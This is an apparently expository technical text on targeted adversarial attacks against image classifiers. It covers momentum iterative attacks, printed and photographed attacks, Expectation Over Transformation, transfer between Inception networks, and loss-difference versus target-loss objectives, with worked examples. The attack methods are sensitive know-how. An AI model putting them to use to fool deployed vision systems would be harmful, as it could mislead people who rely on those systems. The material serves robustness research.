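The 2016 attack forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken the step. Dong and colleagues keep a running total instead. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, print the targeted version in full (the original paper's formula lacks the gradient symbol in one place):

gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇J(x'ₙ, t) / ‖∇J(x'ₙ, t)‖₁

x'ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x'ₙ − α sign(gₙ₊₁))

The total g starts at zero. Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The number μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. With μ = 0 this is the ordinary iterative attack, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the normalized gradients so far with equal weight.

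Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can interfere with momentum because it moves the image away from the point the update rule computed. Dong and colleagues avoid most of the problem by setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. The image then can't move more than ε from the original, and only the pixel range still needs clipping.

Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, but this doesn't necessarily lower the loss further on the network under attack. In the two-value example, momentum with μ = 1 moves b to 3 and then back to 2, and the final loss is still 2.5. In the test on six combined networks, the target success rate with momentum was 99.5% to 99.8%, practically the same as without it.

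Dong and colleagues nevertheless won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition with this method. For targeted attacks they used μ = 1, with 40 steps for budgets below 8 and 20 steps for larger ones. Attacks in that contest had to transfer to unseen classifiers, and momentum helps most with such transfer.

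## How targeted images fare on camera and on other models

The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM or the basic iterative method when it used the network's weights and the network received the images unaltered. But when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed images from these attacks, or tested them on a different network, FGSM images kept their effect most often and least-likely-class images least often.

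### Printing and photographing the images

Kurakin and colleagues printed pairs of clean and attacked images on an office printer, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner. They photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light, roughly head-on, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. A program used the QR codes to straighten each photo and crop every image to its original size. They discarded every photo in which the program missed a code, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images. Inception v3 then classified the rest. They did nothing to make the attacked images more robust to this process.

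The experiment used 102 images for each attack and budget. In the average case, the images were chosen at random. The prefiltered case simulated an attacker who prints only promising images. It included an image only if Inception v3 classified the clean version correctly and gave the attacked version a wrong label with a probability of at least 80%, with the correct label outside its top five.

To measure the damage to the attack, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate:

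d = (images right when clean, wrong when attacked, right again after the change) / (images right when clean, wrong when attacked)

Suppose a classifier labels 80 clean images correctly, an attack makes it mislabel 50 of them, and photographing the attacked images restores the correct label for 20 of those 50. The destruction rate is then 20/50, or 40%, and a lower rate is better for the attacker.

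| Top-1 destruction rate | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, average | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely, average | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Iterative least-likely, prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

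The average-case rates are based on fewer than 102 images because the formula counts only successful attacks. At ε = 16, it counts about 50 images for FGSM and 80 for the least-likely-class attack. Differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too large to be.

On the randomly chosen images at ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was stronger than FGSM before photographing but weaker after. Photographing raised accuracy under the least-likely-class attack from 1.0% to 60.0%, while accuracy under FGSM barely changed, from 36.3% to 36.4%. In the prefiltered case at ε = 2, Inception v3 correctly classified 93.1% of the photographed least-likely-class images and 92.2% of the clean ones, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect.

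None of these figures is a target success rate, but they limit how high that rate could be. In the prefiltered case at ε = 16, only 12.5% of the photographed least-likely-class images got any wrong label, so at most 12.5% could have got the target label.

### Why confident successes were more fragile

Prefiltering, which removes the borderline successes, lowered the destruction rate for FGSM at all four budgets. It raised the rate for the two iterative attacks in all eight comparisons, although an attacker would expect it to help.

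Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence by subtly adjusting pixel values to one another, and that a photograph doesn't preserve these adjustments. After the label changes, an iterative attack uses its remaining steps to make the wrong class still more probable, and part of that gain may depend on exact pixel values. Selecting the most confident results would then favour the images that depend most on this fine-tuning. FGSM takes a single step and can't fine-tune, so a confident success probably means that the step carried the image well past the decision boundary.

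At ε = 16, Inception v3 recognised 95.8% of the clean photos in the prefiltered least-likely-class set, but only 81.8% in the FGSM set. Filtering for confident FGSM successes seems to have selected pictures that the network was more likely to misclassify on camera even without an attack. That would lower FGSM's prefiltered destruction rate somewhat, but can't explain a rate as low as 5.1%.

### Blur, noise, compression and lighting

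Photographing an image changes it in many ways at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to apply simple changes one at a time to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative successes and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every success. FGSM images were again the most robust and least-likely-class images the least.

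Brightness and contrast adjustments change all pixels in the same way, so they largely preserve the pattern the attack added. Blur averages neighbouring pixels. If three neighbours have changed by +16, −16 and +16, their average change is only about 5, whereas three changes of +16 still average 16. Blur therefore most weakens fine patterns, such as those the iterative attacks produce.

These transformations can also harm the classifier. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. Light JPEG compression slightly improved detection under attack, but stronger compression made it worse than no compression.

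### Distance, and averaging over transformations

The head-on photographs did not test large changes in viewpoint. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed stop signs with perturbations meant to hide them from YOLO, an object detector, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. From the shorter distance to the longer, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 78% to 82% for FGSM. The iterative images therefore survived better at 0.5 metres, contrary to the ranking on Inception v3. The detector recognised only 28% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the rates at that distance are based on few signs. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an adversarial image that works under most viewing conditions.

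Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), includes the changes in the attack itself. If T is a random transformation, such as a rotation with some added noise, the attacker looks for an image x' that minimises

average over T of [J(T(x'), t) + λ · distance(T(x'), T(x))]

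The first term is the target loss after the transformation. The second, weighted by λ, penalises visible change. At each step the attacker draws new transformations, computes the gradient through them and updates the underlying image. A pattern that works at only one alignment does little to lower the average target loss.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a random target for each. Under random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints.

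| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the turtle missed its target, the label was often a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster".

The fragility that Kurakin and colleagues measured therefore came largely from optimising for one exact set of pixel values, and is not inherent in targeted attacks. However, averaging over a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. Athalye and colleagues also penalised colour distance instead of limiting the change to each pixel value, so their success rates don't show what an attacker could achieve on camera at ε = 16. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks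 For Camera-based Smart Systems* and still consider physical attacks harder than digital ones because of lighting, distance and the camera.

### Transfer between four Inception networks

An attacked image can fail to fool a different network even if its pixels are unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with four networks trained separately on ImageNet. Models A and B were both Inception v3 and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Model C was Inception v3 with a different activation function (the nonlinear operation between layers), and model D was Inception v4. They used one model to create attacked versions of 1,000 random photographs, then tested the images on the others.

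Their transfer rate counts only photographs that the source model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when attacked. It is the share of those that the second model also misclassifies. They separately reported the second model's error rate on all 1,000 attacked images. These are the top-1 figures for images made on model A at ε = 16:

| Attack | Transfer rate to B | to C | to D | Error rate on B | on C | on D |
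|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| Basic iterative | 46% | 45% | 33% | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| Iterative least-likely | 13% | 13% | 9% | 32% | 31% | 27% |

FGSM's transfer rate on model B is 10 points higher than the basic iterative attack's, but their error rates are nearly equal. The least-likely-class attack does worst on both measures, though its error rate is more than twice its transfer rate.

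The number of images behind each percentage explains most of this. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of the 1,000 clean photographs, or roughly 220. If those stay misclassified under attack, the transfer rate covers only model A's other errors.

| Attack | Errors on A | Successes counted (estimate) | Of those, wrong on B (estimate) | All errors on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 650 | 430 | 240 | 520 |
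| Basic iterative | 780 | 560 | 260 | 510 |
| Iterative least-likely | 1,000 | 780 | 100 | 320 |

For the least-likely-class attack, only about 100 of model B's 320 errors come from transferred successes. Nearly all the others are on photographs that model A misclassified before the attack, many of which model B would have misclassified anyway. The basic iterative attack transfers a smaller share of its successes than FGSM, but it succeeds more often, so the totals are nearly equal.

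The filter also favours FGSM, because photographs that can be attacked successfully in a single step are probably easy to attack on any network. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, found that whether an adversarial image transferred depended mostly on the original picture. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same digit and 0.18 across the whole set.

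The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who can check images on their own model before using them. If the attacker instead needs to cause as many errors as possible across a fixed set of photographs, the relevant measure is the error rate, and there is little reason to prefer FGSM to the basic iterative attack.

Neither measure shows whether the second model outputs the target class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports that separately, as the percentage of images reaching the target on the source model that also reach it on the second. One-step attacks transfer well only when any wrong label counts as success. Dong and colleagues made targeted images on six combined networks at ε = 48 and also tested them on a seventh. When the seventh had ordinary training, one-step images reached the target at most 0.5% of the time and plain iterative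 images 3.3% to 9.0%.

### Overfitting and the other explanations

Kurakin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that iterative attacks may transfer poorly because they overfit to the parameters of the network they are run on. An overfitted image exploits details of model A's weights that model B doesn't share. The two models had the same architecture and training data, so the low transfer between them must come from differences that arose by chance in training.

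Later experiments support this for untargeted attacks. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 with the budget fixed at 16, the plain iterative attack on Inception v3 fooled other networks less and less often. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, kept the step size and step-count rule of Kurakin and colleagues but randomly resized and padded the image at about half the steps. The error rate on Inception v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for FGSM, and the attack still fooled the source network on 99.9% of images. As in EOT, varying the input made it harder for the attack to exploit details that matter only for one exact image, but Xie and colleagues don't average over several transformations at each step.

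Iteration doesn't always hurt transfer, however. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared FGSM with a five-step attack on six ImageNet networks. The five-step attack transferred better for 22 of the 30 ordered pairs. The eight exceptions all involved images made on a VGG network and shown to a ResNet or DenseNet. Between the two DenseNets, the five-step attack was nearly twice as successful as FGSM. Any overfitting must therefore depend on the networks and settings as well as the number of steps.

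Only 13% of the least-likely-class successes transferred from A to B, compared with 46% for the basic iterative attack. Overfitting through repeated steps also can't explain this gap, because both attacks used the same step size, number of steps and budget. They differed in their objective, so the harder target is the more likely cause. An untargeted attack keeps lowering the true class's logit, so it may cause an error on model B even if its effect is weaker there. In the targeted attack, once the true class has become improbable on model A, lowering its logit further barely reduces the target loss. If the target's logit then rises less on model B than on model A, the true class can still have the highest logit on B.

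Studies of target success also find that difficult targets transfer worse. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) varied the target by its rank in the network's original prediction. With the cross-entropy target loss, the transferred target success rate fell from 89.9% for the second-ranked class to 25.1% for the 1,000th. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) similarly proposes that in speech recognition, where a target can be an entire sentence, more specific targets transfer worse even if the attack succeeds on the source model. Target difficulty and overfitting are compatible explanations, because reaching a harder target may require exploiting more of the source network's peculiarities, which may cause more overfitting.

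The targeted attack may also have run for too few steps to transfer well. Kurakin and colleagues used only 20 steps at ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 for 20, 100 and 300 steps, and the target success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 26.9% to 39.4% and then 42.6%. But the longer attacks included momentum and random resizing, and the extra steps didn't help when VGG-16 was the source, so running the 2016 attack for longer might not have improved transfer. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reviews several later objectives that improve targeted transfer further.

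The size of the perturbation could matter too, since iterative attacks may change many pixel values by less than the limit ε. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of successes on the source model by less than 1% but the number that transferred by more than 20%. Dong and colleagues suggest that momentum may improve transfer partly by making the total change larger, so their momentum results don't distinguish this explanation from overfitting. The random-resizing experiment is better evidence for overfitting, since there is no obvious reason resizing would enlarge the perturbation. A direct test would compare one-step and iterative images whose perturbations have the same L2 length.

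## Subtracting the target loss from the true-class loss

The targeted attacks of Kurakin and colleagues only lower the target loss J(x, t), and their formula has no term for the true class. An attacker who knows the true class can instead look for the altered image x' that maximises the loss difference,

J(x', y) − J(x', t)

within the perturbation budget. The first term grows as the true class becomes less probable, and the second shrinks as the target becomes more probable. This looks like a strictly stronger attack, because it seems to add a second useful effect to the first. But lowering the target loss already makes the true class less probable, and the extra term has a cost: it cancels the downward pressure on every other rival class.

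### The softmax normaliser cancels

Both losses contain the same normaliser, log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), which drops out of the subtraction:

J(x', y) − J(x', t) = [log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_y] − [log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_t] = z_t − z_y

For the dog photograph with "aeroplane" as the target, the true-class loss is 0.13 and the target loss is 5.13, so the loss difference is −5. Subtracting the dog logit from the aeroplane logit gives the same result, −1 − 4 = −5. A positive loss difference means that the classifier gives the target a higher probability than the true class.

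The attacker can therefore skip the softmax and run backpropagation once from z_t − z_y, which takes about as much computation as the target loss does. If a classifier returns only probabilities, log(p_t / p_y) is the same number. The one-step attack is

x' = x + ε sign(∇(z_t − z_y))

with a plus sign, because the attacker wants this quantity to rise. The iterative version takes smaller steps of the same kind and clips after each one, as before.

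### Where the formula appears

One source of the loss difference is *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. Its slides show a picture that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence and, after a faint change, "airliner" with 99%. A slide deck by Zhang (2020), which follows the tutorial and shares its title, gives the objective and code for a similar case. ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a pig "hog" with a probability of 0.9961. With a budget of 2 levels out of 255, thirty steps that only raised the true-class loss changed the label to "wombat". A hundred steps on the loss difference changed it to "airliner". These steps used the gradient itself, without the sign function, and clipped the result to the budget.

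*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) derives the same cancellation for an attacker who cannot compute gradients. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on many images, querying the classifier only once or twice per image. The loss difference suits this setting because it scores each query with two logits. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues also add the untargeted loss to a targeted attack, to push the image away from its original label while it approaches the target.

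The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) presents the loss difference as the targeted form of FGSM, although the original 2014 method had no target. Its formulas define the perturbation as the one that maximises the loss difference when added to the image, but then subtract it. Taken literally, this moves the image away from the target, at least near the starting point.

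The loss difference requires a true label, which the attacks of Kurakin and colleagues do not. If the attacker doesn't have one, Willmott and colleagues substitute the non-target class with the highest logit. This is the true class when the network classifies the image correctly, and a better choice than the true class when it doesn't. For example, if the network already labels a dog photograph "wolf", lowering the logit of "dog" does nothing to remove "wolf" from first place.

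### What each loss does to the logits

*JMA* (2024) explains that an attack on the target's cross-entropy loss works directly on only the target's score, but the softmax makes the other scores fall as that one rises.

The gradient with respect to the logits shows how much each class is affected. Let e_k be a list with one entry per class, holding 1 for class k and 0 for all the others, and let p be the list of predicted probabilities. The gradient of the normaliser log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) is p. So raising the true-class loss moves the logits along p − e_y, and lowering the target loss moves them along e_t − p. The sum of these two directions is e_t − e_y. For the dog photograph, the entries are:

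| Direction | dog | wolf | aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the true-class loss: p − e_y | −0.124 | +0.118 | +0.006 |
| Lower the target loss: e_t − p | −0.876 | −0.118 | +0.994 |
| Raise the loss difference: e_t − e_y | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Lowering the target loss already pushes "dog" down with a weight of 0.876, so the true-class term adds only 0.124. For "wolf" the two terms cancel exactly, because raising the true-class loss pushes every wrong class up in proportion to its probability, and lowering the target loss pushes "wolf" down by the same amount.

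The direction for the target loss is also a weighted sum of contests between the target and each rival:

e_t − p = Σₖ pₖ(e_t − eₖ), summed over every class k except t

For the dog photograph, that is 0.876 times "aeroplane minus dog" plus 0.118 times "aeroplane minus wolf". Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) derive the same sum in *Logit Margin Matters*, using the weights of a network's last layer. The coefficients in the sum change during an attack. If "wolf" becomes the most probable class, most of the weight shifts to the "wolf" term. The loss difference keeps all its weight on the true class, even after that class has become much less probable than another.

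These are directions in the space of logits, but the attacker can change only the input. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by its logit's entry in the direction. A zero entry for "wolf" therefore means that the attack doesn't account for how a change to the image affects the "wolf" logit, which can still rise or fall.

### A weighted family

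The attacker can also include the true-class loss with a weight β of zero or more, maximising

β J(x', y) − J(x', t) = z_t − β z_y − (1 − β) log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The corresponding direction in the logits is

e_t − β e_y − (1 − β) p

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary targeted attack, and β = 1 gives the loss difference. Values in between give a weighted average of the two directions. The normaliser cancels completely only at β = 1.

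| β | dog | wolf | aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.876 | −0.118 | +0.994 |
| 0.5 | −0.938 | −0.059 | +0.997 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.124 | +0.118 | +1.006 |

Above β = 1, the entry for "wolf" becomes positive, so the attack also pushes toward a class the attacker doesn't want. As β grows further, the true-class term dominates and the sign step approaches untargeted FGSM.

### When the two steps are the same

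With only two classes, e_t − p equals p_y(e_t − e_y). The gradients of the two objectives then differ only by the positive factor p_y, which the sign function discards, so the steps are identical.

With more classes, the steps are nearly identical if the model gives the true class a probability close to 1. They differ at an input value only when the other rivals' terms in the weighted sum have the opposite sign to the true class's term and outweigh it. In the dog photograph, "dog" is 7.4 times as probable as "wolf", so the steps differ at a pixel value only if changing it affects the difference between the "aeroplane" and "wolf" logits more than 7.4 times as strongly as the difference between the "aeroplane" and "dog" logits, and in the opposite direction. For the pig photograph, where all the other classes together have a probability of 0.0039, the factor is at least 255.

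We can roughly estimate how many values this affects by assuming that the gradients of the logits are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and that a single rival holds all or nearly all of the remaining probability. The two steps would then disagree on about 0.1% of the values in the pig photograph and 3.5% in the dog photograph. If the true class had a probability of 57% and the rival 35%, they would disagree on about 12%. Real gradients aren't independent, so the actual shares could be quite different, but should also grow as the rivals gain probability.

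The two objectives also tend to give different gradient signs at input values that barely affect the gap between the target and true-class scores, since the other classes can most easily outweigh a small effect on that gap. Adding the true-class term should therefore help little in a single-step attack on a very confident classifier.

An iterative attack may begin with the same steps whether it uses the target loss or the loss difference. These steps take probability from the true class, and some of it may go to other classes before it reaches the target class. Once those other classes have gained probability, the two objectives can lead to different changes to the image.

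### Does a shrinking gradient matter?

The true-class loss has almost no gradient when the model is nearly certain of the true class, because p − e_y is then close to zero, and the target loss has almost none once a successful attack has made the model nearly certain of the target. Weng and colleagues work this out for two classes, where a lead of 6 in the logits gives the target a probability of about 99.8% and a lead of 20 leaves the other class with only about two billionths. The gradient of the loss difference with respect to the logits is always e_t − e_y, so its size doesn't change.

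This is an important advantage for attacks that use the raw gradient. Zhang ran one on handwritten digits, taking 1,000 steps with a step size of 10,000 to raise the true-class loss. It did little better than FGSM, and one image of a 0 did not seem to change at all, because the gradients were tiny. To address this, Zhang took the sign of the gradient, which makes every step the same size.

For a sign attack, then, a smaller gradient isn't a weaker attack in itself. Dividing e_t − p by 1 − p_t gives

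e_t − Σₖ qₖeₖ, where qₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_t) and the sum leaves out t

Here qₖ is class k's share of the total probability of the non-target classes, so the most probable of these classes get the most weight. The shares always add up to 1, which keeps the direction well defined even if that total is one in a billion.

Silva and Najafirad describe a query-based attack whose objective has this gradient. The attack maximises the logarithm of the target's probability minus the logarithm of the sum of all the other probabilities. This objective keeps rising at a useful rate when the target loss has almost flattened out, but a sign attack would take the same steps with this objective as with the target loss, apart from rounding.

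Rounding can change the direction of the attack's step. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability as exactly 1 if it is within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, which happens in the two-class case when the target's lead exceeds about 17. The target's entry in e_t − p then becomes zero while the rivals' entries remain slightly negative, so the attack still pushes the rivals down but no longer pushes the target up. At a lead of a little over 100, the rivals' probabilities also round to zero and the sign step stops moving the image.

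By that point the attack has long since succeeded on the attacked model, so the problem mainly affects attackers who want the target class to lead by a large margin. The direction matters much earlier, while the target class still has a lower score.

### An example where the loss difference needs less change

The two steps can produce different labels even in a linear classifier with three inputs and three classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. All three inputs start at 0, so the starting logits equal the biases.

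| Class | Weights on the three inputs | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Target t | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| True class y | −3, −1, +1 | 2 |
| Rival r | −3, −3, −2 | 1.5 |

The target's logit is always 0, so the attacker has to bring both other logits below 0. The softmax probabilities are 57% for y, 35% for r and 8% for t.

The gradient of the loss difference is the target's weights minus the true class's weights, (3, 1, −1). Lowering the target loss instead follows (2.77, 1.62, 0.12), the sum of the two contests weighted by 0.57 and 0.35. The two directions agree about the first two inputs but not the third. With ε = 0.5, the steps give these logits:

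| Step | Change to the inputs | z_t | z_y | z_r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | y |
| Untargeted FGSM | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | r |
| Lower the target loss | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | y |
| Raise the loss difference | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | t |

Raising the third input increases the logit of y and decreases that of r. At the starting point, r is probable enough that the second effect outweighs the first, so the target-loss step raises this input. But the changes to the first two inputs already reduce the logit of r to −1.5 and make the logits of y and the target equal at 0. Only y is then still competing with the target, and raising the third input puts y's logit above the target's again. The loss-difference step lowers that input, and the classifier predicts the target.

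The target-loss step is worse even at reducing the target loss, which it lowers from 2.55 to 1.00, while the loss-difference step lowers it to 0.79. The linear approximation at the starting point predicts the reverse, with a final loss of 0.30 for the target-loss step and 0.42 for the loss-difference step. It doesn't account for r losing most of its probability during the step.

An attacker who combines the two losses has to subtract the target loss from the true-class loss before taking the sign of the gradient. Here, the FGSM step on the true-class loss has signs (+, −, −), and the target-loss step has signs (+, +, +). If the attacker instead adds these two steps and clips the result to the budget, the changes to the second and third inputs cancel, and only the first input changes, by 0.5. The logits are then 0 for t, 0.5 for y and 0 for r, so the classifier still outputs y.

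With a larger budget the target-loss step would also reach the target, but it needs ε above 0.67, compared with 0.4 for the loss difference. No attack on this classifier could succeed with less than 0.4. The target must overtake the true class, and in a linear model the smallest budget that allows this is

(z_y − z_t) / Σᵢ|∂(z_t − z_y)/∂xᵢ|

which here is 2 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The step on the loss difference always closes the gap to the true class at this minimum. If no other rival is ahead of the target at that point, no targeted attack on a linear classifier can do better.

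### An example where a third class takes over

The next example gives the rival weights (1, −1, −4) and a bias of 1, raises the budget to ε = 0.8, and keeps everything else the same. The starting probabilities are 67% for y, 24% for r and 9% for t. The negative gradient of the target loss is (1.75, 0.91, 0.31), so the target-loss step again increases all three inputs. The direction for the loss difference is still (3, 1, −1), because it doesn't depend on the rival's weights.

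| Step | Change to the inputs | z_t | z_y | z_r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | y |
| Lower the target loss | +0.8, +0.8, +0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.2 | t |
| Raise the loss difference | +0.8, +0.8, −0.8 | 0 | −2.0 | 4.2 | r |

This time the step on the target loss succeeds and the step on the loss difference fails. After the first two changes, the true class has a logit of −1.2, already below the target's, while r is still at 1. Raising the third input would lower r sharply, but the loss-difference step lowers that input instead. This pushes the true class further below the target than necessary and raises r far above both.

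The loss difference improves from −2 to +2 even though the target's probability falls from 9% to 1.5%, so an attacker who monitored only the loss difference would think the attack was going well. Changing the budget wouldn't help, because this step lowers the true class and raises r at every ε. Adding the true-class loss has turned a working targeted step into the untargeted FGSM step, which has the same signs in this example, (+, +, −), and so produces the same altered input.

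The weighted family can solve both examples. In the first, any β between about 0.11 and 2.6 produces the step that reaches the target. In the second, β has to be below about 0.24. A value of 0.2 works in both, but only because these ranges happen to overlap, so there is no particular reason to prefer it for other problems. Trying several values takes little compute in a single-step attack, because the attacker can compute the gradients of the two losses once, combine them with each β, and run the classifier on each result to see which reaches the target.

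### Repeating the step

Recomputing the gradient after small steps helps the target loss more than the loss difference in these examples. In the first, the target-loss attack initially raises the third input, but starts lowering it after a movement of about 0.04, once r has lost enough probability. With very small steps, the third input ends near −0.27 and the classifier outputs the target. In the second example, the third input settles near 0.72 under the same attack, and the classifier also outputs the target.

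In a linear classifier, the loss difference has the same gradient everywhere, so many small steps lead to the same final input as one large step and don't solve the problem with r. In a deep network, the gradients of the individual logits change with the image, so later steps may happen to lower r. But the objective doesn't reward lowering r, because r has a weight of zero at every step.

### Which rivals get in the way

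The target has to beat its highest rival, as Chan notes, but the loss difference compares it only with the true class.

A low target loss is better evidence of success. If it falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the target class has more than half of the probability, so it must be the classifier's output. With three or more classes, no value of the loss difference guarantees this, because a third class can always have a higher logit. The attack can still succeed with a target loss above 0.69, as the first example shows.

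The budget required also depends on the rival's starting logit and how it responds to the step. Suppose a step on the dog photograph raises "aeroplane" and lowers "dog" at the same rate, while leaving "wolf" unchanged at 2. "Aeroplane" starts at −1 and "dog" at 4, so they meet at 1.5, where the classifier outputs "wolf". The attack has to continue until "aeroplane" passes 2, by which time "dog" has fallen to 1. The gap between "aeroplane" and "dog" has then changed by 6, instead of the 5 needed for them to meet, which takes 20% more budget if the logits respond linearly.

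Under these assumptions, a rival class whose logit the step doesn't change can prevent the target from ranking first only if that logit is above the midpoint between the initial logits of the target and the true class. Choosing the least-likely class as the target lowers this midpoint and leaves more rivals above it.

Rivals are less of a problem when they respond to the input much as the true class does. In the first example, the weights of r resemble those of y on the first two inputs, so the changes that lower y also lower r. In the second, raising the first input raises r and lowers y. Breeds of dog presumably share many features, so an attack that makes one breed less probable may often weaken similar breeds too. The target-loss attack then uses part of its budget on rivals that would have fallen anyway, so the loss difference is more efficient. The loss difference is riskier when the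 changes that lower the true class raise a rival.

An attacker can avoid the third-class failure by finding the highest-scoring class other than the target at every step, as a margin loss does. The loss difference becomes such a margin loss if the attacker updates Willmott and colleagues' substitute for the true label at each step. The failure can still occur if the attacker chooses the substitute only once, on the clean image.

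### When any wrong class will do

Landing in a third class matters only if the attacker needs the chosen label. In the second example, the loss-difference attack led to class r by a large margin, which would count as a success in an untargeted test.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses the loss difference in its MultiTargeted attack, which targets a different wrong class on each restart and counts any misclassification as a success.

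A linear classifier with one input and three classes illustrates the benefit of MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. Only one of the two wrong classes can outscore the true class within the perturbation budget, and it does so at the lower end of the permitted range. An ordinary untargeted attack follows whichever wrong class currently scores higher, so it may start on the other side and move towards the upper end, where the classifier is still correct. With two random starts, the untargeted attack succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds.

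Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a million random classifiers of this kind. When a successful attack existed, MultiTargeted always found one. The ordinary attack with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class could overtake the true one.

Gowal and colleagues also prove that this holds for any linear classifier and any convex set of permitted changes, provided there is at least one restart for each wrong class. If a misclassification is possible, at least one wrong class can overtake the true class, and maximising that class's loss difference will find a point where it does. A third class may score even higher at that point, but the input is still misclassified. The proof does not generally apply to deep networks, and they construct cases in which the ordinary attack does better.

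## Which objective works best when the model is known or can be queried

A margin loss beat the target loss in a slow white-box attack, but the target loss worked better than a margin loss in the paper that introduced a query-based attack. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adding the true-class term under a sign step, so the arguments for and against it rest on derivations and small examples.

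### Seven objectives with the same optimiser

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that produces the target label. They minimise

distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where f is an objective meant to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target, and c sets its weight. They tried seven versions of f on 1,000 handwritten-digit examples, measuring the change by its L2 norm. For each example they searched over 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a general-purpose gradient optimiser, for each value.

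| Objective to minimise | Random target: success | Average change | Hardest target: success | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Highest rival probability minus target probability | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Smoothed version of the same | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| 0.5 minus target probability | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| A logarithm of the target probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
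| Highest rival logit minus target logit | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Smoothed version of the same | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the low figures for the three unreliable objectives come from the easier cases. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, the gap between logits needed the least change, and the target loss needed 25% to 29% more. Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap. Their seven objectives did not include the plain loss difference.

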